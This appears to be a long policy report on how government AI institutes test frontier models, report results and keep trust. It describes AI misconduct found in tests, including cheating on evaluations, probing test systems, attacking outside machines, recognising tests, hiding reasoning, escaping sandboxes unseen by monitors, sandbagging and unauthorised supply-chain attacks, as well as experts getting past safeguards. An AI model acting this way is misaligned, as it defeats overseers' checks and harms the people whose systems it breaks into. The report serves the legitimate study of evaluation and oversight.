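| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
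| Simplified tasks on the way to self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below human experts, 2022 | About 60% above them, 2025 |

The biology comparison used more than 280 questions that AISI kept private. The human experts, who had PhDs or similar experience, scored 38%, so a model that did 60% better than they did scored roughly 61%.

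Models in 2025 were better at single steps than at whole tasks. They could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases but could not reliably assemble them into a finished design. In the self-replication tests, they did best at early stages such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though the effort required had grown. An expert needed ten minutes to get one model to answer forbidden biology questions of all kinds, and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later. Safeguards had improved unevenly, most visibly against biological misuse, where some companies had invested heavily. More capable models were hardly any better defended, as differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted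 attack. These figures describe experts' success in getting an answer, and don't show that a novice could do the same or that the answer would be correct.

AISI also studied persuasion, which needs human subjects. Participants discussed a political issue with a model, and researchers compared their change in views with that of a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than size, so a small open model could rival a much larger one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. AISI lists the study as published in *Science* in December 2025.

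A separate study gave a more reassuring result. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In AISI's experiments, using a chatbot increased people's belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones about as much as an ordinary internet search did. The two findings are compatible because most people who ask a chatbot about an election are not talking to a model that someone has set up to change their minds. They show how much a result about influence depends on the situation researchers choose to test.

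### Cyber ability in 2026

The cyber figures in the Trends Report went out of date within months. AISI tracks progress using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a given probability. AISI calculates the horizon for each leading model and fits an exponential curve to the results. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, using an 80% probability of success. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks.

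Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every five months grows about 5.3-fold. At the faster rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 85 minutes in a year.

Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's six longest tasks would each take an expert eight hours or more. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six and GPT-5.5 solved the same five. AISI could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and its suite had no harder tasks to show where the two models began to fail.

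AISI therefore relies increasingly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. The first, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on it. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. On a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the most recent models averaged fewer than two steps.

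Within months, a later version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three. GPT-5.5 finished the first in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to say which model was better, but no earlier model had finished either range.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the newest result, from 1 December 2026, on the institute's hardest range so far. The range simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route in. Both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would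 not get the same performance.

AISI based its July estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on two kinds of test. On individual tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gave less weight to the second comparison because it used few ranges, and because a model that stalls on one may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

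None of this shows how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview or the Astra models. AISI measured the gap between open models and closed models that predate the April jump, and said its result did not predict whether open developers would repeat that jump.

### Scores that are too low or too high

Incomplete elicitation makes scores too low. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare new models with old ones, and accepts that this understates what the new ones can do. On the ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. An attacker could buy the same improvement for $85 a run, with no extra skill. AISI also often lacks access to the tools for retraining a model, and does not always build a special scaffold for each one. Its figures are best read as lower bounds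 on what a model can do.

Cheating can push scores the other way. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI checked had tried to break the rules of a task in its cyber tests. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. When a set-up mistake made one task impossible, the model kept trying. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing system, and set off a security alert.

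A model that finds the answer online has shown some resourcefulness, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. AISI staff read the records of test runs before publishing results, and to their knowledge no published score includes a cheat. Testers with only a few days' access may not have time to do this. Asking the model whether it cheated is not a substitute, because models did not consistently report their cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

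Test questions or solutions can also leak into a model's training data. AISI keeps many of its questions private to prevent this and to prevent misuse, but this means outside scientists cannot examine those questions and judge how good they are.

A test is of little use once every model scores near the top. Without the token limit, models now succeed so often on AISI's individual cyber tasks that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. Comparisons with humans are also weaker for longer tasks. AISI has timed few experts on its longest tasks, and its estimates of how long a person would need for The Last Ones range from 14 hours in the research paper to 20 in the July comparison.

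AISI's accident with Mythos 5 in July 2026 added another constraint. AISI had given models internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter access controls. The tests are now safer, but probably less realistic where a real attacker would rely on the open internet.

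### From ability to harm

Even an accurate score is limited evidence about real attacks. In the first two ranges, the model started inside the network, no security staff were there to detect it or shut it out, and it faced no penalty for triggering an alarm. In biology, someone with the materials and practical skill still has to carry out the written instructions. AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding may partly reflect persistence, since people who keep asking the model questions may also keep trying the task.

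Despite these objections, the results deserve weight, at least for cyber attacks. In spring 2026 models had beaten only weakly defended networks with deliberately planted flaws, but by December two models had beaten a better defended network without such flaws. Governments also want to know about an ability before criminals use it, and evidence from real attacks would come too late for that. Officials can use the tests to warn that a given kind of attack has become feasible, but not to predict how many attacks will follow or how much damage they will do.

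### Why evidence about alignment is weaker

Ability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests examine what it will do when it has a choice. AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Testers put a model in a simulated situation where it could misbehave and see whether it does. In April 2026, AISI described using simulations of an AI company's internal work to check whether early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research.

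One success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, and if the model fails, testers can give it more tokens or better tools. They have no similar way to follow up when a model behaves well, because good behaviour in one simulation may not carry over to another, and pushing the model harder only shows how it behaves under pressure.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of the 43 runs in AISI's incident, often enough for a tester to notice. If a model did so in one run in a hundred, a tester would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no cases in 43 runs. Yet at that rate, the model would do it about 10,000 times in a million customer tasks.

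Both problems get worse if the model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Good behaviour from a model that recognises a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and simulated offices and networks contain plenty of clues that they are tests. In April 2026, AISI placed an openly available agent in a sealed-off part of its research system, and the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the staff operating it.

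AISI published its fullest evidence on monitoring on 2 December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Monitors are usually other AI models that check an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and try to stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI had warned in May that this might happen, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. By December it had measurements from its own tests of unreleased models.

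According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in a pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in a test in 96% of runs, but it may not have been sure, and it may have behaved as it would have anyway. Testers can no longer compare these runs with the rest, though, because there are hardly any others. Anthropic had reported a figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. That figure came from a different test, so the two numbers don't measure a rise from one model to the next.

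Written reasoning has been the testers' best way to find out why a model acted as it did, and models now depend on it less. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI found models doing this only when explicitly instructed to, and had no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

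In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected version of the sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. If it made an attempt in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall. AISI tested an early version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Because AISI told the models to escape, the experiment measures how well they can avoid notice when instructed to, but provides little evidence about whether they would choose to.

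These findings make an earlier AISI result less reassuring. For the Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. It found no model that reasoned openly about doing so, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. AISI acknowledged in 2025 that its search could have missed sandbagging that left no trace in the text. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less such a search can rule out. Sandbagging would also undermine ability tests, because a low score might not reflect what the model can do.

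The Mythos 5 incident shows how hard it is to interpret even bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the original exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. This reasoning does not fully excuse the model, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less of it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

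Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these reruns, and either better training or a better ability to recognise tests would explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, even though both studied the same incident and one of them had full access to the models.

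AISI still expects monitors to catch misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves, and it acknowledges in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring methods are still poorly understood.

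## How test results are reported to ministers, officials and the public

AISI reports its scores with many caveats, such as the limit on how many tokens a model could use and the small number of long tasks. A developer's engineers need these details to fix a fault. A minister may need only a sentence, which rarely has room for them. The institutes therefore report the same work in several forms, with different details for each audience.

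### Who receives what

A confidential report to the developer can include the most dangerous material, such as the exact prompts that got past a safeguard, because the company will struggle to fix the weakness without them. Outsiders see neither the report nor the reply, so they often can't tell whether the company acted on the findings.

Private briefings inside government can combine test results with secret intelligence about who might misuse a model. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI works closely with defence science agencies and with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the country on cyber defence. The TRAINS Taskforce does a similar job in the United States. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy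 and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. A minister can question the testers at a briefing, but Parliament has only the minister's account of what the testers said.

Technical papers give other scientists enough of the method to criticise it. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, for example, AISI found that performance rose log-linearly with the computing budget, meaning that each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same amount of progress. This relationship is hard to convey in a ministerial briefing note. Papers also go out of date quickly. This one covers models only up to February 2026, and by May a newer model had completed both ranges it describes.

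AISI can publish a short post on one model much faster. It published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced the model. Developers also include some of the institutes' findings in their system cards. Those passages reach people who are about to use the model, but the developer chooses which findings to include.

Summaries for general readers reach the widest audience and can cover subjects that a security briefing would probably leave out. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, includes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, in which 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so daily.

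Some of the simplification happens inside AISI. In the heading of one of the five findings, it claimed that models had far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology. In the text underneath, it said this only of biology and described chemistry as "fast catching up". It also reported the average score for biologists with PhDs as 40% to 50% in the text but 38% in the chart caption.

The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was more careful about science, limiting the comparison with PhD-level researchers to knowledge tests. It was less careful about safeguards, describing a roughly 40-fold increase in the time AISI needed to get past a model's safety rules without mentioning that the figure came from tests of biological misuse, one of the best defended areas. It also said a model had completed a cyber task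 requiring "up to" ten years' experience, where AISI had written "over" ten.

### The decision to publish the Trends Report

When AISI released the Trends Report in December 2025, it said it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It said it was changing this because AI was progressing quickly. It reasoned that if the technology was about to affect many parts of people's lives, the public needed evidence about it that they could understand.

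The factsheet adds that the government wanted to build trust, counter hype and misinformation, and draw attention to AISI's work. The last aim is partly promotional, but publication also helps ministers, who can quote a public result in Parliament and point critics to the evidence. Within six weeks, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute published its findings "so that we can all take account of them", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

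The press release says that the Trends Report is not intended to make policy recommendations, predict the future or assess real-world risks today. It doesn't explain why AISI leaves out recommendations, but the reason may be that AISI does the testing and ministers decide policy. Even if tests show that models complete longer cyber tasks than they did a year ago, whether the government should respond with a new law, more money for cyber defence or nothing at all depends on costs and on how much risk the public will accept. AISI's staff also work for ministers, who would find it awkward if AISI publicly called for a law they opposed. And developers might be less willing to share a model if AISI were likely to call for regulation when it reported the results.

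Even a report without recommendations is not neutral, because AISI chooses what to measure and which results to put first. AISI also gives advice elsewhere. In its May 2026 post on cyber capability, it told organisations to invest in strong basic security "now", and its directors wrote publicly to the prime minister that November.

### How one finding reached Parliament

The government first publicised AISI's estimate of how quickly models are progressing to longer cyber tasks in its December press release, which gave a doubling time of eight months. AISI revised the figure internally in February 2026, and the technology secretary and the security minister used a similar one in an open letter to businesses on 15 April (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). AISI published its own account four weeks later, on 13 May. Press reports followed, including CyberScoop's *Researchers say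 AI just broke every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability*. On 7 September the AI minister reported the result to Parliament in a written statement, HCWS314 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).

| Date | Source | What doubles | How often | Conditions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Government press release | Duration of "some" cyber tasks that AI can complete without human direction | Roughly every 8 months | Controlled tests, not a prediction |
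| 15 April 2026 | Kendall and Jarvis | "Frontier model capabilities" | Every 4 months | None |
| 13 May 2026 | AISI | Length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80% success | Every 4.7 months | Token limit, few long tasks, few human timings, doubt about the newest trend |
| May 2026 | CyberScoop | The same, measured by how long a human expert takes | About every 5 months | 80% success, few models, few human timings, doubt about the newest trend |
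| 7 September 2026 | Narayan | Length of cyber tasks that models "could reliably complete" | Every 5 months | Reliability, without the percentage |

The April letter changed the finding most. AISI had estimated the length of certain cyber tasks, but the ministers wrote of "capabilities" in general, which have no agreed unit and so cannot meaningfully double. They also gave a doubling time of four months, which means eightfold growth in a year, while AISI later published 4.7 months, which means slightly less than sixfold. Four months is just outside the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI got by leaving out one model at a time. The ministers may have had a newer calculation that included Mythos Preview, or someone may have rounded the figure down. Businesses could not find out which, because AISI had not yet published its estimate.

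The letter's practical purpose, however, was to get companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, meet the government's basic security standard and sign up for the NCSC's warning service. That advice would have been sensible at either rate, and waiting for AISI's post would have delayed it by a month.

Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, then repeated the letter's claim, telling its readers that AISI's data suggested cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every four months. It restored the word "cyber" but, like the letter, did not mention task length. The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about AISI's separate evaluation of Mythos Preview. It called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any AISI had tested before, whereas the ministers had called it "substantially more capable" at cyber offence.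 AISI's post partly supports both descriptions, because it reported continued improvement on individual exercises and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. An operator who received both letters could still have been unsure how serious the threat was.

Specialist journalists handled the May post fairly well. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quoted the estimate with its success rate and token limit. CyberScoop kept most of the caveats, although its headline about models breaking "every benchmark" claimed much more than they allowed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* described task length as "cyber capabilities", and the "all" in its headline referred to two ranges, but it kept AISI's doubt about whether the latest jump was a new trend. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*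 said that newer models had doubled the length of their tasks in 4.7 months, which sounds like a single event. AISI had estimated an average rate over more than a year, during which the length doubled about three times.

By September the official wording had improved. Narayan restored the task length, limited the claim to cyber tasks, gave late 2024 as the starting point and said that AISI had published the result in May, so readers could look it up. Rounding 4.7 months to five makes little difference. "Reliably" is less exact, because a model with an 80% success rate fails one time in five, which is more often than the word suggests.

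Narayan did not mention that AISI's token limit had held down the newest models' scores, which made the finding sound weaker than it was. Other omissions made it sound stronger. He did not say that only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, or that the results could not show how models would fare against well-defended systems. He wrote that the "most recent models" substantially exceeded the trend, but left out AISI's warning that this might be an isolated jump. AISI had been referring to two models from April, but a reader in September, after a summer of new releases, could easily have thought he meant newer ones.

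Three days before Narayan's statement, the House of Commons science committee had written to him, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking for an update on several issues, including agents that had escaped their test limits. His statement used AISI's estimate to introduce a series of such incidents, one of them at AISI. The estimate is good evidence that agents can complete longer tasks without help, but it provides almost no evidence about how often they exceed their instructions, which was the subject of most of the statement.

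Members of Parliament would probably have reached the same view of the general direction if they had seen all the caveats. Those caveats would matter more to someone deciding how soon hospitals or power companies must be ready. For that decision, the doubt about the newest models and the lack of defended targets are more important than the difference between four months and five.

### The American halt

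CAISI also used to publish test results. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites two public evaluations, of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. They compared the Chinese models with American ones and warned of security weaknesses. Even then, the public saw only part of CAISI's work, because the 40 or more evaluations it had completed by May included tests of unreleased models.

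On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. CAISI would continue testing and sharing results with other agencies. The officials acted amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. They included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American testers had seen them.

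The pause was to last while officials implemented an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. According to Budd's letter, the order required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's sources. There were also doubts about the new group's capacity. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

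The order is public, but the evidence that the centre was told to stop publishing comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Later events support the report. Members of Congress were asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing, and ABC News reported in November that it still had not resumed. By then the pause had lasted five months, even though the administration had finalised its testing framework in August but not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

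The scope of the halt is unclear. In 2026, NIST published a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so officials may treat reports on foreign models differently.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June. He accepted much of the security argument, including the risk that adversaries might steal American technology, and praised the NSA's expertise. But he asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its findings "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. The second argument would justify publishing reports only on foreign models, which would leave buyers with no government evidence about American ones.

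### Weighing secrecy against publication

The security case for secrecy is strongest for methods, because criminals could use a working attack, or a prompt that defeats a safeguard, as soon as it is published. An overall score helps them much less. AISI had published scores for Mythos Preview in April and May, so CAISI's silence from June could not conceal how good that model was at hacking. American tests may produce more sensitive results, such as how a model performs against a particular government network, but officials could withhold those and still release a summary.

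Secrecy also lets people speak more freely. Testers can tell a developer about a suspicion they cannot yet prove, and officials can give a minister a rough guess without defending it in public. If every document might be published, companies would probably share fewer internal records and testers might soften their drafts.

An institute that publishes also risks losing access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks of AISI's August report on Mythos 5, though the White House may have been the reason. Either way, an institute that relies on voluntary access has to consider how the next company will react to an embarrassing report.

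But results that stay private are hard to check. In June 2026, when sceptics suggested that Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of its Mythos models, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It could not have done so if every tester had reported only to government. In a smaller example, anyone who wanted to compare the ministers' "4 months" with AISI's work had to wait for the May post.

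Foreign governments also benefit from publication, especially those without testing teams. Some have private arrangements; in May 2026, for example, AISI and Australia's institute agreed to share research findings. Governments without such arrangements depend largely on what the institutes and developers choose to publish.

AISI has mostly published its results while withholding dangerous methods, and it often delays publication. For example, it measured the gap between open and closed models during 2025 but first published an analysis in July 2026. Delay makes results less useful when models improve this fast. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about half in the three months between AISI's February estimate and its May post.

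Another compromise is to publish results without naming the systems tested. In the Trends Report, AISI did not identify the two systems whose safeguards differed 40-fold. This spares the developer of the weaker system embarrassment and may keep it cooperative, but customers can't use the result to choose a safer product. By spring 2026 AISI was naming Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in its cyber results. But those posts ranked models by ability, and a developer probably minds a high hacking score less than a low safeguards score.

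In both countries, the government that receives the findings can also influence what the public sees of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is in a different position because it works for Congress, not the president. In November 2026, while CAISSI was still silent, the GAO published an investigation of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the chatbots' safeguards failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. The GAO can tell the public about products already on the market, but unlike CAISSI, it has no agreements to test new models before release.

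## Why officials, developers and scientists trust the institutes, and why some do not

Few people who rely on an institute's findings can check them, so they judge a finding partly by who produced it and how.

### What the institutes have in their favour

AISI gained early credibility by hiring people other researchers already respected. AISI says it hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, besides its senior recruits from companies and universities. In an early account of its methods, it said that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, would lead its work on how AI affects people and society. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay. A developer's engineers are more likely to accept criticism from someone who has built similar systems, and such a person is harder to mislead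 about what the company could have tested.

AISI also has no model to sell. This mattered in summer 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the products were. AISI reported an incident of its own a few days later, but it was harder to suspect of the same motive because it earns nothing from either company's sales.

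AISI still has interests of its own. A body that studies dangers has a stronger case for funding when those dangers look serious, and AISI lists shaping global policymaking among its aims. But it has also published reassuring results, including a finding that chatbots informed British voters about as well as internet searches did.

The institutes' access to secret government expertise matters most to officials. In October 2024 AISI argued that state-backed testers are uniquely able to bring national security information into their evaluations. Secret information is a poor way to win over scientists, because they can't see it to judge its quality.

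Peer review reassures scientists more. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's then director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that AISI's study of political persuasion, published in *Science*, had more than 76,000 participants. The journal's referees examined the study's methods, which is good evidence that AISI's researchers can meet academic standards. It is weaker evidence of the quality of a cyber test that AISI ran in the week before a launch and published itself.

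### Inspect and the problem of checking results

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024 for anyone to use and modify. To write an evaluation in Inspect, a tester supplies questions or challenges, a procedure for putting them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers. The procedure can give the model tools, such as a command line, and let it work through many steps. The tester can score each answer by comparing it with a known solution or by having a second model grade it. Inspect then runs the evaluation on whichever model the tester chooses and records the messages, tool use and scores.

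Suppose one team reports that a model solved 60% of a set of tasks, and a second team runs the same evaluation on the same model with the same software and gets 45%. The teams can compare their records and may find that one allowed more tokens, or that the scoring rule rejected some correct answers. If each team had written its own software, the difference could come from any of hundreds of small choices.

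Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Beaumont says companies and academics use it too. AISI has also released dozens of ready-made evaluations, a tool called Inspect Scout for analysing the records of test runs, and, in June 2026, parts of the research system behind its own tests. A fault in Inspect could produce the same error in several laboratories, so agreement between two teams is more convincing if they used different software.

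An outsider would need more than Inspect to repeat one of AISI's most important tests, because AISI keeps many of its questions private and only the developer can supply a version of the model with its safeguards off. Beaumont wrote that developers keep working with AISI partly because its evaluations are "reproducible". A developer may be able to reproduce them, since it has the model and can ask AISI about the method, but most university scientists can't.

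Two methods partly substitute for checks by outside academics. AISI calculated a similar doubling time for task length from METR's separate data, which makes it less likely that a quirk in AISI's own tasks produced the trend. A second institute with the same access can also repeat a test, as the American centre could when it and AISI tested models jointly. Neither method lets a sceptical academic check a particular score, and AISI cannot fix that by releasing more software.

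### Staff, former ministers and the Clifford case

Recruits from developers bring loyalties as well as knowledge. They may have friends at their old company or still own shares in it, and a tester who hopes to join a developer later has a reason not to offend it. Such conflicts of interest could influence even an honest tester's judgement about whether a borderline result deserves a warning, or how long to keep trying to break a safeguard.

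AISI would lose many of the people best able to do the work if it refused to hire anyone who had worked at a developer. It could instead reduce the risk of conflicts of interest by having staff declare their financial interests, keeping them away from tests of a former employer's models, and making them wait before taking a job with a company whose models they had tested.

Politicians and advisers have also moved towards jobs with the developers. In 2025 Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, sought advice from ACOBA, the committee that advised on former ministers' jobs, about taking a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. *Business Appointment Application* (2025) contains ACOBA's response. Two years earlier, Sunak had announced that Anthropic had promised Britain early access to its models.

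A more public dispute followed in September 2026 over Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. On 2 September the public learned that he was also joining Anthropic, in a job that involved dealing with governments. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that holding both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made before agreeing to this, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by keeping the person out of certain decisions.

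Anthropic had said that Matt Clifford's role there would not conflict with his role as chair of ARIA (Figueiredo, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, 2026). Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA on 7 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). Onwurah said that questions remained.

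The science minister, McDonald (2026), answered some of them on 18 September. Officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, including that he would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford would stay until 6 November under stricter rules. Until then, ARIA would not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and would report to its parent department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

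Onwurah complained about ARIA and did not accuse AISI of any fault. The case is still relevant to trust in AISI because both bodies work in a small field where the same people advise ministers, fund research and work for developers. Officials had thought the August arrangement adequate, but it lasted less than a week once the public knew about the job. Private safeguards did little to reassure people outside government, who judge a conflict of interest by what they can see.

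AISI would also struggle to copy the strictest of ARIA's temporary rules. ARIA could go two months without an Anthropic partnership, but if AISI did the same, it would lose access to some of the most capable models in the world.

### Partners, contractors and ministers

AISI does joint research with several of the companies whose models it tests. In late 2025 it agreed with Google DeepMind to share data and publish research jointly. It has also worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. These projects give AISI's researchers data they could not get elsewhere, but they also mean AISI would lose more if it fell out with a company.

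AISI's publications suggest that this has not silenced it, although outsiders can't tell what it leaves out. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own products. AISI published this while the White House was still asking developers to hold back new models, a time when the institute had good reason to keep OpenAI friendly.

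METR is more open about its terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They reported that the company redacted nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes, none to their conclusions. They also said that they had relied only on Anthropic's own report. These disclosures let readers take the review's limits into account. AISI has not published its access terms, but it could attach a similar statement to each of its evaluations without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

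Some of AISI's work involves private testing firms. It ran an exercise with Gray Swan that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, and it worked with Irregular to study how token limits affect scores on cybersecurity tests. Irregular also tests models for OpenAI. According to Country News, OpenAI disclosed that a set-up mistake by Irregular had let agents connect to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during evaluations built by the same unnamed partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed one of the four cases, which staff found only while collecting records to share with METR.

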